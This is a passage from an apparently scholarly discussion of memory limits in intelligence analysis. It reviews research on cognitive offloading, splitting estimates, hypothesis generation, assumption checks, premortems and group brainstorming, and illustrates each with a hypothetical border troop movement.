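These experiments show that paper is more reliable than memory, but Heuer's premise also requires that writing free up capacity for other things. Some evidence supports this. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff note in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) that people who have stored irrelevant information in a device do better on an unrelated task afterwards and remember unrelated material better. *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) also discusses the possibility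 that saving some material frees resources for the rest. But remembering a second list is a much simpler use of spare capacity than weighing conflicting reports.

The arrangement of information on the page also matters. In a 1987 paper on diagrams, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon used problems about pulleys and geometry to show that two records can contain the same information and still take very different amounts of work to use. A reader of a long text has to search for each fact and remember it while searching for the next. A good diagram groups the facts that a person needs together, and lets the reader see some conclusions at a glance that would otherwise take several steps of reasoning.

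A paragraph could contain all twenty-four judgments in the border case, but a reader checking how well the evidence fitted an invasion would have to search it for six of them. In a table, those six form a column. A timeline would be better for checking whether the fuel trucks arrived before the order canceling leave, since the table would be little help with that. Larkin and Simon also stressed that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it.

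Later research supports this. *Get the unbalance right* cites work in which people extracted information better from a complicated graphic when they could rearrange its elements. In *Experimental evidence for diagramming benefits in science writing*, Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2017) studied students learning to write introductions to research papers, and their experiments indicated that diagramming the argument helped. Such students often fail to find and include evidence against their hypothesis, or offer no strong evidence for it, and analysts make similar mistakes.

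### What people then remember less well

People tend to forget what they have written down. Grinschgl and colleagues showed 172 students a grid of 12 pictures in one window of a tablet and had them rebuild it in another. Only one window was open at a time, so the students could either memorize several pictures at each look or keep going back. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open, which discouraged them from going back.

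The students who could look without a delay looked 3.6 times per grid on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Excluding the delays, they took 49 seconds per grid instead of 55, and they made no more mistakes. But in a surprise memory test afterwards, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, while the others managed 7.1. They recognized almost as many pictures as the others (10.6 and 10.9), so their trouble was mainly in remembering which picture went where. Oberauer's participants had a similar problem when their word lists grew longer.

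Two further experiments, each with another 172 students, tested whether knowing about the memory test in advance helped. Students who knew about it looked back less and remembered more. In the last experiment, the researchers forced some students to look back as much as possible, and those who knew a test was coming made up for almost all of the harm to their recall. People can apparently use the mental capacity they save by looking back to learn the material, but they may not unless they intend to.

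In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) asked whether people who save a list also forget how its items are related. Participants typed two lists of words into a computer and used the saved lists in the tests that followed, so they learned to trust them. The third list had 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories. Half of the participants knew they would not have this list during the test. The others expected to have it and found out only at the test that they would not.

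The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 40 students each time. Those who had trusted the list recalled fewer words, by more than two standard deviations both times (Cohen's d of 2.28 and 2.44). They also recalled words from fewer categories (d of 1.85 and 1.81) and were less likely to recall words from the same category together (d of 1.04 and 1.40). When they saw the words again mixed with new ones, they recognized 68 percent of the old words, while the other group recognized about 85 percent, and they mistook more of the new words for old ones.

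Earlier studies had found that memory for relations survived offloading, but they used lists of 10 to 15 words that all belonged to one theme or category. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that such strong connections are harder to lose. A file of intelligence reports on several subjects, arriving in no particular order, is more like the long, mixed list that Magen and Tomer-Offen used.

According to *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. An analyst could easily face this problem in a briefing if a policymaker asks about a particular report and the table is back at the office.

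An analyst who no longer remembers how earlier reports fit together may not notice when a new report contradicts one of them. A written record helps only if the analyst looks at it again. Magen and Tomer-Offen recommend organizing stored information to show how items are related, and a matrix does this better than a folder of notes.

### When it helps to split an estimate

The weak premise in Heuer's argument is that freeing working memory leads to better judgments. His multiplication example makes this premise look stronger than it is. Anyone who can multiply knows that 6 times 8 is 48, and the rules of arithmetic guarantee that correct parts add up to a correct answer. In intelligence analysis, the parts are uncertain judgments, and no rule guarantees that combining them will give a correct answer.

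Psychologists have tested decomposition most directly with estimates of quantities. In one early study, people had to estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. They could guess the total directly, or guess how many people owned a camera and how many packs each owner used, then multiply the two. Armstrong and two colleagues concluded in 1975 that splitting an estimate this way usually improves accuracy and seldom harms it. In 1988, MacGregor and two colleagues also found that it improved accuracy.

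MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalyzed both studies and reached a more cautious conclusion. Six of the quantities in the 1988 study were very large and people's guesses at them differed widely, such as the amount of mail post offices handled. Direct guesses at these were typically wrong by a factor of 99, and split estimates by a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed, such as the number of physicians, direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 1.8 and split estimates by a factor of 2.3.

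Splitting a problem can backfire partly because errors compound when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With four such parts, the result is more than double the correct figure. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one part is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the product is only 4 percent too low.

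Splitting should therefore work best under three conditions:

- The whole is hard to estimate directly.
- People can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the whole.
- The errors in the parts do not all tend to run in the same direction.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested their conclusion on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate quantities either directly or in parts. The table gives the typical error as a ratio, where 1 is perfect and 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

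| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of split estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
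| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large numbers, although the improvements for shoes and pants could easily have been due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four small numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong put the typical improvement for the large numbers at about twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

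The estimates of the number of Argentine immigrants went wrong because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. People's guesses at each part varied just as widely, so splitting the problem replaced one uncertain number with several. One part involved the population of the United States, which the typical participant misjudged by a factor of nearly two. An analyst would look that figure up, and being able to replace guesses with known figures is one of the better reasons to split an estimate.

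Splitting estimates also made people slightly less confident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 10.9 percent were. Those who split their estimates expected 32.6 percent and achieved 9.0 percent. They were slightly less overconfident only because their confidence had fallen. They were no more accurate by this strict measure because splitting had mostly helped by turning wild guesses into moderately bad ones. The result also does not support the Defense Intelligence Agency's promise that using more techniques will make analysts more confident.

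MacGregor and Armstrong advise people to consider splitting an estimate into parts only if they are very unsure of the answer and it is likely to be a very large number. Several people should then estimate both the whole and the parts. If their direct estimates of the whole agree more closely than the totals calculated from their parts, it is better not to split the problem.

Under these rules, an estimate of the fuel that two brigades use in a month might be worth splitting into parts. The experiment did not test probabilities, so its results may not apply to the probability of an invasion. It also did not test matrices, which add their parts instead of multiplying them. Adding keeps errors from compounding as they do in multiplication, but errors in the same direction still don't cancel. An analyst who is convinced that war is coming may score every row of a matrix slightly too high for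 invasion, and the total will contain all of those errors.

### How rigid the structure should be

Structured techniques differ in how much they control the order of the work. Franklin wrote down reasons whenever they occurred to him, while many official techniques prescribe a sequence of steps. A fixed sequence can burden memory, because an analyst who thinks of a new explanation at the wrong moment has to remember it until the right step. But it also makes steps harder to skip, including those that might undermine the analyst's favorite explanation.

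Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, compared the two approaches in an experiment. One group of participants used no technique, another used a typical structured technique with steps in a set order, and a third used TRACE, a more flexible system the researchers had designed after interviewing nine current and former analysts. The researchers recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree, but they were not analysts. They worked on invented intelligence problems, and the researchers graded their reasoning with a detailed scoring guide.

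People who used TRACE reasoned better than both other groups. An earlier paper from the same project, by Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), also found that a light structure worked better than a rigid one. Both techniques in the 2021 experiment put the problem on a screen, so externalization alone cannot explain why one produced better reasoning than the other. Some people in a control group discovered that they could add comments to the source document. This gave them a simple way to externalize the problem, which may have made the benefit of TRACE look smaller than it was.

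The experiment measured the quality of people's reasoning, not whether they reached the right answer. In a 2009 lecture that Stromer-Galley and colleagues cite, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor test of a technique because circumstances change and a judgment expressed as a probability is hard to call right or wrong. This is a fair objection to judging a technique by a single forecast, but it is much weaker when researchers can score hundreds of forecasts, as they did with the Canadian analysts. A scoring guide for reasoning may also reward people for spelling out their arguments, which a good tool makes them do whether or not their conclusions improve.

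Newer software does some of the decomposition itself. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a tool in which an AI model extracts claims, evidence and assumptions from documents and displays them as a graph that the user can edit. They demonstrated it to four professionals, none of them an intelligence analyst, and did not measure whether it made judgments more accurate. One of the four, a consultant, worried about handing this work to a model, because organizing the documents was also a way to understand them.

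## Why people think of too few possibilities

A written table helps an analyst keep track of explanations, but only the ones he or she has already thought of. Suppose the government in the border case distrusts the two brigades and has sent them to the frontier to keep them away from the capital. None of the four explanations covers this, so the analyst will get the wrong answer however carefully he or she fills in the table.

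Psychologists call coming up with explanations hypothesis generation. Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio (2014), in *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making*, list intelligence analysis among the fields that depend on it, along with medicine, auditing and finding faults in nuclear power plants. Much of the research treats it as a kind of recall, in which the evidence brings a few explanations to mind and the person judges each one against the others.

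### How explanations come to mind

Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, turned this idea into a computer model called HyGene. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, describe its six steps, which would run roughly like this in the border case:

1. The fuel trucks and the canceled leave activate memories of past episodes with similar features.
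2. The memories that are active enough merge into a composite, in which the closest matches count most.
3. The model compares this composite with all the explanations stored in general knowledge.
4. Explanations come to mind one at a time, with good matches the most likely to appear. Each joins a set of "leading contenders" if it is more active than the weakest member. Working memory limits the size of the set, and the search ends after too many failures to find anything new.
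5. The model calculates the probability of an explanation by comparing its strength in memory with the strengths of all the contenders.
6. The contenders guide the search for further evidence.

The first step strongly favors close matches. HyGene codes each feature of an episode as +1 or −1, or as 0 if it is missing. When no features are missing, the activation of a memory is

A = ((matches − mismatches)/N)³,

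where N is the number of features. An old episode that matches the present one on nine features out of ten has a similarity of 0.8 and an activation of 0.512. One that matches on seven has a similarity of 0.4, half as much, but its activation is only 0.064, an eighth as much. In the simulations by Sprenger and colleagues, a memory needed an activation of at least 0.166 to count, so the second episode would have contributed nothing. An analyst who once read about a government that moved disloyal troops to a distant border may not think of it now if that case differed from this one in a few conspicuous ways.

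The HyGene model has separate limits on how long a person searches memory for explanations and how many they can keep in mind at once. Writing explanations down helps with the second limit but does not prolong the search, which time pressure or low motivation can end early.

The last step makes an omission harder to correct. If nobody has considered that some brigades might be disloyal, nobody will ask for reports on their officers, and the lack of reports may make the existing list of possibilities look adequate.

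Recall can be only part of the explanation, because people have to construct possibilities that have never happened. *Option generation in decision making* reviews studies of how many options people think of. In most of these studies, expertise in the subject made little difference. General intelligence and retrieval from long-term memory seemed to play some part. In fairly complex problems, an important predictor was the ability to produce many ideas on demand, measured by asking people for unusual uses of an object.

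People also tend to construct possibilities that are close to what they know. Spellman describes a story in which a Mr. Jones takes the scenic route home, brakes at a yellow light and is hit by a drunk driver. When researchers asked people to change the story so that it ended differently, most had him take his usual route, drive through the light or meet a sober driver. Few suggested that he might have stayed home from work. Analysts who imagine how a crisis could turn out differently may make similarly small changes.

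### Probabilities that add up to too much

A short list of explanations also affects how probable each one seems. In HyGene, the probability of an explanation is its strength divided by the total strength of the explanations in mind. The table applies this rule to invented strengths for the border case and assumes that the analyst thinks of the strongest rivals first.

| Explanation | Strength in memory | Probability with one rival in mind | With two rivals | With all three |
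|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 4 | 57% | 44% | 40% |
| Pressure on the neighbor | 3 | 43% | 33% | 30% |
| Response to a threat | 2 | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Invasion | 1 | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Total | | 153% | 112.5% | 100% |

An analyst who compares each explanation with only one rival puts the chance of invasion at 20 percent instead of 10. The analyst overestimates whichever explanation he or she is judging, so a policymaker who asks only about invasion may get too high a figure, and one who asks only about an exercise may be too reassured.

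The unpacking effect is people's tendency to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability given to the whole. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the share of deaths due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. Others, who judged the parts separately, gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. People who read "natural causes" apparently do not think of all the causes it covers, and naming some of them serves as a reminder. The effect also appears in trials of analysis of competing hypotheses and in scenario exercises.

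*Probability judgment and subadditivity* (Dougherty and Hunter, 2003) examined how this excess relates to working memory. According to Sprenger and colleagues' summary of this line of research, people with more working-memory capacity or more time compared each possibility with more alternatives. People judged a possibility less probable when they considered more alternatives or stronger ones. But people with large working memories also tend to be better at mathematics, which might have explained the result. Sprenger and colleagues therefore changed the load on people's memory instead of only comparing people with different capacities.

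In the first experiment, 167 people imagined waiting tables at a diner and learned what four regular customers ordered over 50 days. Each customer had his own menu of eight items. The participants then judged how likely each customer was to order each item, while trying to remember between one and eight letters. The eight probabilities for each customer should have added to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 262 percent when people had one letter to remember and 272 percent when they had eight. People with more working-memory capacity gave lower totals, though the correlations were weak (−0.19 to −0.28).

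A second experiment gave 73 students a more demanding distraction, pressing keys in response to musical tones. Their totals, which left out the rarest items on each menu, rose from 177 percent when the tones followed a regular order to 192 percent when the order was random.

Overload made the excess worse but accounts for only a small part of it. In the first experiment, eight letters added 10 points to totals that were already more than 160 points too high. Some of the excess may have come from the answer keys, which allowed only steps of 10 percent. Rounding the true frequencies to the nearest step would by itself give a total of 120 percent.

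Random errors of memory could also produce an excess, even if people considered every alternative. Suppose a person estimates a probability by counting remembered instances, and misreads a fraction d of them. An event with a true probability of p then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)p + d. For n possibilities that cover every case and do not overlap, the estimates add up to

1 + (n − 2)d.

With eight menu items and an error rate of 10 percent, the total comes to 160 percent. If this explanation is right, dividing a question into more parts will raise the total even when nobody has forgotten anything.

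A third experiment, with 101 students, gives more direct support to the idea that missing alternatives matter. The students were distracted while learning the orders, but not while making their judgments. Those with the harder distraction later recalled fewer menu items and gave higher totals. Once the researchers accounted for how many items each student recalled, the distraction made no further difference. HyGene correctly predicted the poorer recall but wrongly predicted lower totals, because in the model poor learning weakens the possibility being judged more than it weakens the alternatives.

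An analyst can correct much of the excess by writing down a probability for every explanation and dividing each by the total. In the table above, this changes the figures for one rival to 37, 28, 22 and 13 percent, close to the correct 40, 30, 20 and 10. The load in the first experiment also did not measurably affect how well people ranked the items by likelihood. But dividing by the total cannot correct for an explanation missing from the list, because it splits the full 100 percent among those already there.

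### Lists that look complete

When people list possible explanations, they tend to underestimate how much they have left out. Around 1980, Charles Gettys, Tom Mehle and colleagues asked people to list possible explanations for a set of facts, such as the symptoms of a faulty car, and to estimate the chance that the true explanation was on the list. The lists were incomplete, and people overestimated this chance. They probably judged how likely the missing explanations were by how easily they came to mind, and these had not come to mind when they made their lists.

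Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1978 that people also overlook gaps in lists that someone else has drawn up. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, including one for all other problems. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one missing three main branches.

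| Branch | Full tree | Tree with three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Starting system | 20 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Ignition system | 14 | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 |
| Vandalism | 5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

The three missing branches accounted for 39 failures in the full tree, so people who saw the shorter version should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put only 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics also failed to allow enough for what was missing. Splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important, much as unpacking does.

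Forgetting may not explain the whole result. Someone who thought of a faulty ignition but found no heading for it might have counted it under the battery. An analyst could make a similar mistake by counting evidence for an unlisted explanation as support for a row labeled "exercise".

The experiment suggests that adding a column for "some other explanation" to the analyst's table is not enough, since the fault tree had such a branch and people gave it too little weight. The column would be more useful if the analyst had to name at least two explanations that might belong in it.

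Seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to remember, an effect called part-list cueing. In 1968, Norman Slamecka found that people who saw some words from a list they had studied recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who saw none of them. The same year, John Brown reported a similar result for general knowledge. People who had just studied the names of 25 American states recalled fewer of the other 25 than people who had not.

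One explanation is that the listed items become so easy to recall that they keep coming to mind in place of the others. Another is that the list disrupts the order in which a person would otherwise search their memory, for example by moving across a mental map from west to east. If the second explanation is right, putting the list away should help, and in some experiments it has.

These experiments used words and names, and an explanation for a troop movement may have richer connections to other ideas. An item on a list can also remind people of something related, as Heuer expected when he recommended lists. Still, analysts can guard against the effect with little effort by writing down their own explanations before they look at last year's.

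Putting something into words can have a similar effect. Spellman warns that people who state some of their reasons for a judgment may give those reasons too much weight and become unable to recall others. She compares this to two witnesses who see suspects running from a bombing. The one who has to describe the faces will later be worse at recognizing them, because memory shifts toward the features the witness described. Talking to someone who gave a different description may remove the problem.

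### The key assumptions check

A well-chosen question can help a person recall knowledge they have but are not using. Spellman retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a group on a high school textbook. The members privately estimated that they needed another 1.5 to 2.5 years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's group took eight. The expert had already known about the other groups, but the request for an estimate had not prompted anyone to think about them.

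Specific cues especially help people who find it hard to search their own memory. People with low working-memory capacity usually recall less than others, but in some experiments they recalled just as much when each cue pointed to a small set of items. The question "What else could explain this?" is a very broad cue, and some structured techniques replace it with narrower ones.

The key assumptions check asks what must be true for a judgment to hold. The CIA's *Primer* sets out four steps:

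1. Write down the current judgment.
2. List all the premises, stated or unstated, that it depends on.
3. Ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep the premises that the judgment cannot do without, and note what information would cast doubt on them.

In the border case, suppose the analysts have concluded that the state is putting pressure on its neighbor. One unstated premise is that the government chose these two brigades for what they could do at the border. Asking why this must be true leads to the narrower question of why the government sent these brigades and not others stationed closer. That question could remind an analyst of a report about the loyalty of the brigades' officers.

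The *Primer* illustrates the method with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Early assumptions included that the attacker was white, acted alone and drove a white van. The attackers were a man and a teenage boy, both Black, in a blue car. Once someone has written down "there is one attacker" as an assumption, they can easily think of the possibility that there are two.

The second step is the weak point because analysts have to recall their assumptions before they can question them. The ones they take most for granted are the least likely to come to mind, though a colleague from another office may notice more of these assumptions. Analysts can also find a weak premise and still have no idea what else might be going on.

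The CIA assessment that listed four assumptions cannot show whether the analysts would have found them without such a check. A proper test would give comparable groups of analysts the same evidence, have only one group use the check, and compare the assumptions and explanations each group came up with.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan or judgment has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for project teams. The leader tells the team that the project has ended in disaster, and everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down possible reasons. The leader then collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team uses the reasons to improve the plan.

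Analysts can apply the same steps to a judgment. They might imagine learning six months later that the state was never trying to pressure its neighbor. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest four places to look for the mistake: evidence the analyst misread, evidence that was missing, other paths to the same events, and factors the analyst overlooked. Each is a narrower cue than a general request for criticism. Because people write their lists before they talk, they also search their own memories before hearing anyone else's.

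A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied the explanations people gave for events, including their length and how concrete they were, but did not check them against what really caused the events. The paper is the origin of a claim, often repeated by Klein and others, that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. It does not support the claim in that form, because the figure can only describe how much people produced.

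The paper also found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events in them, when they treated the outcome as certain than when they treated it as possible. Whether they placed it in the past or the future mattered little. For analysts, the important instruction is probably "this judgment was wrong" rather than "imagine it is six months from now".

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a premortem, while others criticized the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any alternative.

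Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not establish how well the plan would have worked. The drop in confidence may simply reflect the unpacking effect, since people who have just described several ways a plan could fail may think failure more likely because they have described it in detail. A premortem is therefore safer for finding missing possibilities than for judging how probable they are.

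Zhong and colleagues tested 15 language models on 988 cases in which the models had to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. They offered the models 12 structured techniques, including an assumptions check and a premortem, but measured only their combined effect. Changes in the ratings of the models' hypotheses ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60. Without the techniques, the models' ratings spanned about 360 points. In some of the cases the researchers inspected, a model worked out several plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final answer.

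## Structured brainstorming

People begin a premortem by searching their own memories, but they cannot recall facts they never learned. Agencies use brainstorming to bring together what several people know. For example, a specialist in a country's domestic politics might see at once why its government would distrust two of its own brigades, a possibility that a specialist in its tanks might never consider.

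*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* describes structured brainstorming as perhaps the most commonly used structured technique. A group can use it to list hypotheses, sources of evidence, possible outcomes or an adversary's likely responses. Finished papers seldom mention it, but Artner and colleagues point out that a session may leave no trace in the text.

### From Osborn's rules to notes on a wall

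The method comes from Alex Osborn, whom *Brainstorming* (Dziak, 2024) describes as a New York advertising designer. Osborn gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve on what others suggest, and do not criticize. He claimed the average person who followed them could think up "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone. The rules make people less afraid to speak, and one person's idea may remind another of something. None of the rules addresses the fact that only one person can speak at a time.

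The intelligence version replaces much of the talking with writing. The CIA's *Primer* sets out twelve steps in two phases: a divergent phase, in which the group collects ideas, and a convergent phase, in which it sorts them. The *Primer* recommends ten to twelve people, including at least one outsider who knows something about the topic but does not share the others' background. Each of the main steps could help with a memory problem, although the *Primer* does not justify them in those terms.

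| Step | Memory problem it could help with |
|---|---|
| The leader displays a focal question in one sentence | People lose track of the exact question and drift toward a more familiar one |
| Everyone writes ideas on adhesive notes, in a few key words | An idea that a person has to keep in mind takes up room needed for the next |
| The notes go up on a wall, and the leader treats them all alike | People know relevant things that nothing has cued |
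| The group continues through two or three pauses | The most familiar ideas come to mind first, and people stop searching too soon |
| The participants sort the notes into clusters without talking | Nobody can compare fifty separate ideas in working memory |
| The group gives each cluster a name | A name turns several ideas into one chunk |
| The group looks again at notes that fit nowhere | An idea with few links to others is easy to forget |
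| Everyone votes for one or two areas to pursue | People forget ideas after the meeting if nobody takes them up |

Suppose seven analysts ask why the government might have moved the two brigades to the border. In the first few minutes, three of them write "exercise", two write "pressure before the talks" and one writes "invasion". After the first pause, an analyst of domestic politics adds "popular general dismissed in May". Another analyst reads this, remembers an old report, and writes "he promoted both brigade commanders". A third has already written "now a day's drive from the capital". During the silent sorting, the analysts put these three notes together, and the group then names the cluster "the government distrusts these brigades", an explanation that nobody had written down and that combines facts from three different people.

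One note, "barracks closed for repairs", fits none of the clusters. The group votes to look into both the barracks and the brigades' loyalty, so the analysts add two explanations to their table and ask for reports on the officers. They should not treat the number of notes as a measure of probability. Three notes that read "exercise" show only that three people thought of the most familiar explanation. Because of the unpacking effect, an explanation may also seem more likely than it is when its cluster is full of detailed notes.

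The Defense Intelligence Agency's version relies more on speech and is meant for groups of five to seven. Everyone writes down at least one idea before the discussion starts, and then the group calls out as many more as it can. If a few strong personalities dominate, the leader can have everyone write instead. The group holds three sessions with breaks between them, the first lasting 45 to 60 minutes or until the group runs out of ideas. Afterwards the members review the results alone. The agency also recommends written notes because people think much faster than they can speak, and those waiting their turn may forget their ideas or become frustrated.

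### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

A group will almost always list more ideas than one person, so a fair test compares it with the same number of people working alone. Researchers pool the lists of the people who worked alone, count each repeated idea once, and call the total the score of a nominal group. If four analysts working alone write down 9, 8, 7 and 6 ideas, and 10 of these 30 are repeats, their nominal group scores 20. Four analysts who talk to each other would have to produce more than 20 different ideas to show that talking helped.

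In 1958, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block first compared real groups with nominal groups, which pool the ideas of people working alone. People followed Osborn's rules for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four, and the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. In 1991, Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas combined 20 studies and again found a large productivity loss in real groups, which grew with group size.

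Researchers had proposed three main explanations. Free riding means people make less effort when the group pools its ideas and nobody can tell who contributed what. Evaluation apprehension is the fear that others will think badly of an idea. Production blocking is the effect of having to wait while someone else speaks. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments with German students, all using 15-minute sessions, to distinguish between these explanations.

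The first experiment tested the effect of free riding. Forty-eight high school students suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. The researchers told some that they would assess each person's output, and others that they would assess only the pooled total. Individual assessment raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in the talking groups and from 65 to 84 in the nominal groups. If free riding were the main problem, it should have closed most of the gap between the two kinds of group. Whether people worked together or alone accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for only 8 percent.

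The students who worked alone also had more good ideas, defined as those that scored well on both originality and feasibility. The nominal groups averaged 9.5 of these and the talking groups 2.5. The average quality of an idea was about the same in both, so the nominal groups had more good ideas largely because they had more ideas overall.

Fear of evaluation greatly reduced the number of ideas people produced alone. In the second experiment, students who thought nobody was judging them produced about 46 ideas per topic, compared with 26 for those who expected judges or other students to assess them. The third experiment tested whether this fear explains the poor results of talking groups. If members of these groups are already inhibited, outside judges should reduce their output much less than that of people working alone. The threat of evaluation lowered the average number of ideas from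 92 to 72 in nominal groups and from 43.5 to 38 in talking groups. This fits the explanation, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. With only two groups in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Analysts may have more to fear from being judged than students do, since they sit with colleagues and superiors whose opinions affect their careers. In a 1969 experiment by Peter Collaros and Lynn Anderson, groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had experience with such groups. The outsider whom the *Primer* recommends including is in much the same position as those members.

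In the fourth experiment, 60 students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat together and talked, while others worked in separate rooms. In three of the conditions, lights in each room showed which of four people was speaking, and in two of these the students could speak only when nobody else was speaking.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 55.7 |
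| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish and hearing them | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish but not hearing them | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms with lights, speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms without lights, speaking at any time | 106.0 |

People who had to wait produced about half as many ideas as people who did not. The three conditions with waiting did not differ from each other to a statistically significant degree, nor did the two without it.

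This is strong evidence for production blocking, but the experiment had only three groups per condition, and the instructions differed between conditions. The researchers told the students who had to wait that they were working in a group, and told those who could speak freely that they were working individually. The students may therefore have differed in motivation as well. Diehl and Stroebe themselves make a similar suggestion, that a person working alone feels obliged to fill the time, while a member of a group can relax and let others talk.

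Mullen and colleagues also thought that social pressures explained the pattern of results across studies better than blocking (having to wait to speak) did. For example, the loss was greater when an experimenter was in the room. Later research continued to support blocking, which *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) identifies as the major cause.

### What waiting does to memory

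The simplest explanation of blocking is that people forget their ideas before they can speak. *Brainstorming in Virtual Teams* mentions this possibility and also suggests that people may withhold ideas that by then seem too close to someone else's or too far from the current topic.

Diehl and Stroebe's last experiment casts doubt on the idea that listening causes the forgetting, because students who could not hear the others did not do clearly better than those who could. People also had enough time to speak, since talk filled only 73 percent of the session in the ordinary groups. The researchers suggested that waiting uses up short-term memory, so someone holding on to one or two ideas until their turn has less room to develop the next.

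*Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* outlines a later theory, in which people come up with ideas by searching long-term memory. A person uses a cue to bring up a set of related knowledge, draws several ideas from it in quick succession, and looks for a new cue when the ideas run out. An analyst thinking about supplies might go from fuel to ammunition to field hospitals, and from there to the blood supplies. If the analyst has to wait at ammunition for a colleague to finish speaking, the related knowledge may fade from working memory, and the analyst may never get to the hospitals.

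Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, tested this in three experiments by imposing delays on individuals at computer terminals. Long delays disrupted the organization of people's ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. Because the delays came from a computer rather than other people, social pressure from a group is a less likely explanation for these results.

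Groups in a 1972 experiment by Thomas Bouchard produced more ideas when members spoke in a fixed order and said "pass" if they had nothing to add. This may be partly because a fixed order makes the wait to speak more predictable. Diehl and Stroebe's explanation was that taking turns makes it obvious who is not contributing.

Groups have trouble even when they only need to remember. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words separately, and then some recall it together while others recall it alone. The groups remember more than any one person would, but less than a nominal group, which is the combined recall of the same number of people working alone, with duplicates counted once. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

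In 1997 Barbara Basden and colleagues proposed that group members disrupt one another's way of searching memory. The same kind of disruption may explain part-list cueing. If one analyst recalls an army's past deployments by year and another by region, each contribution disrupts the other analyst's search. In Basden's experiments, the loss disappeared when each member had a different part of the list to recall.

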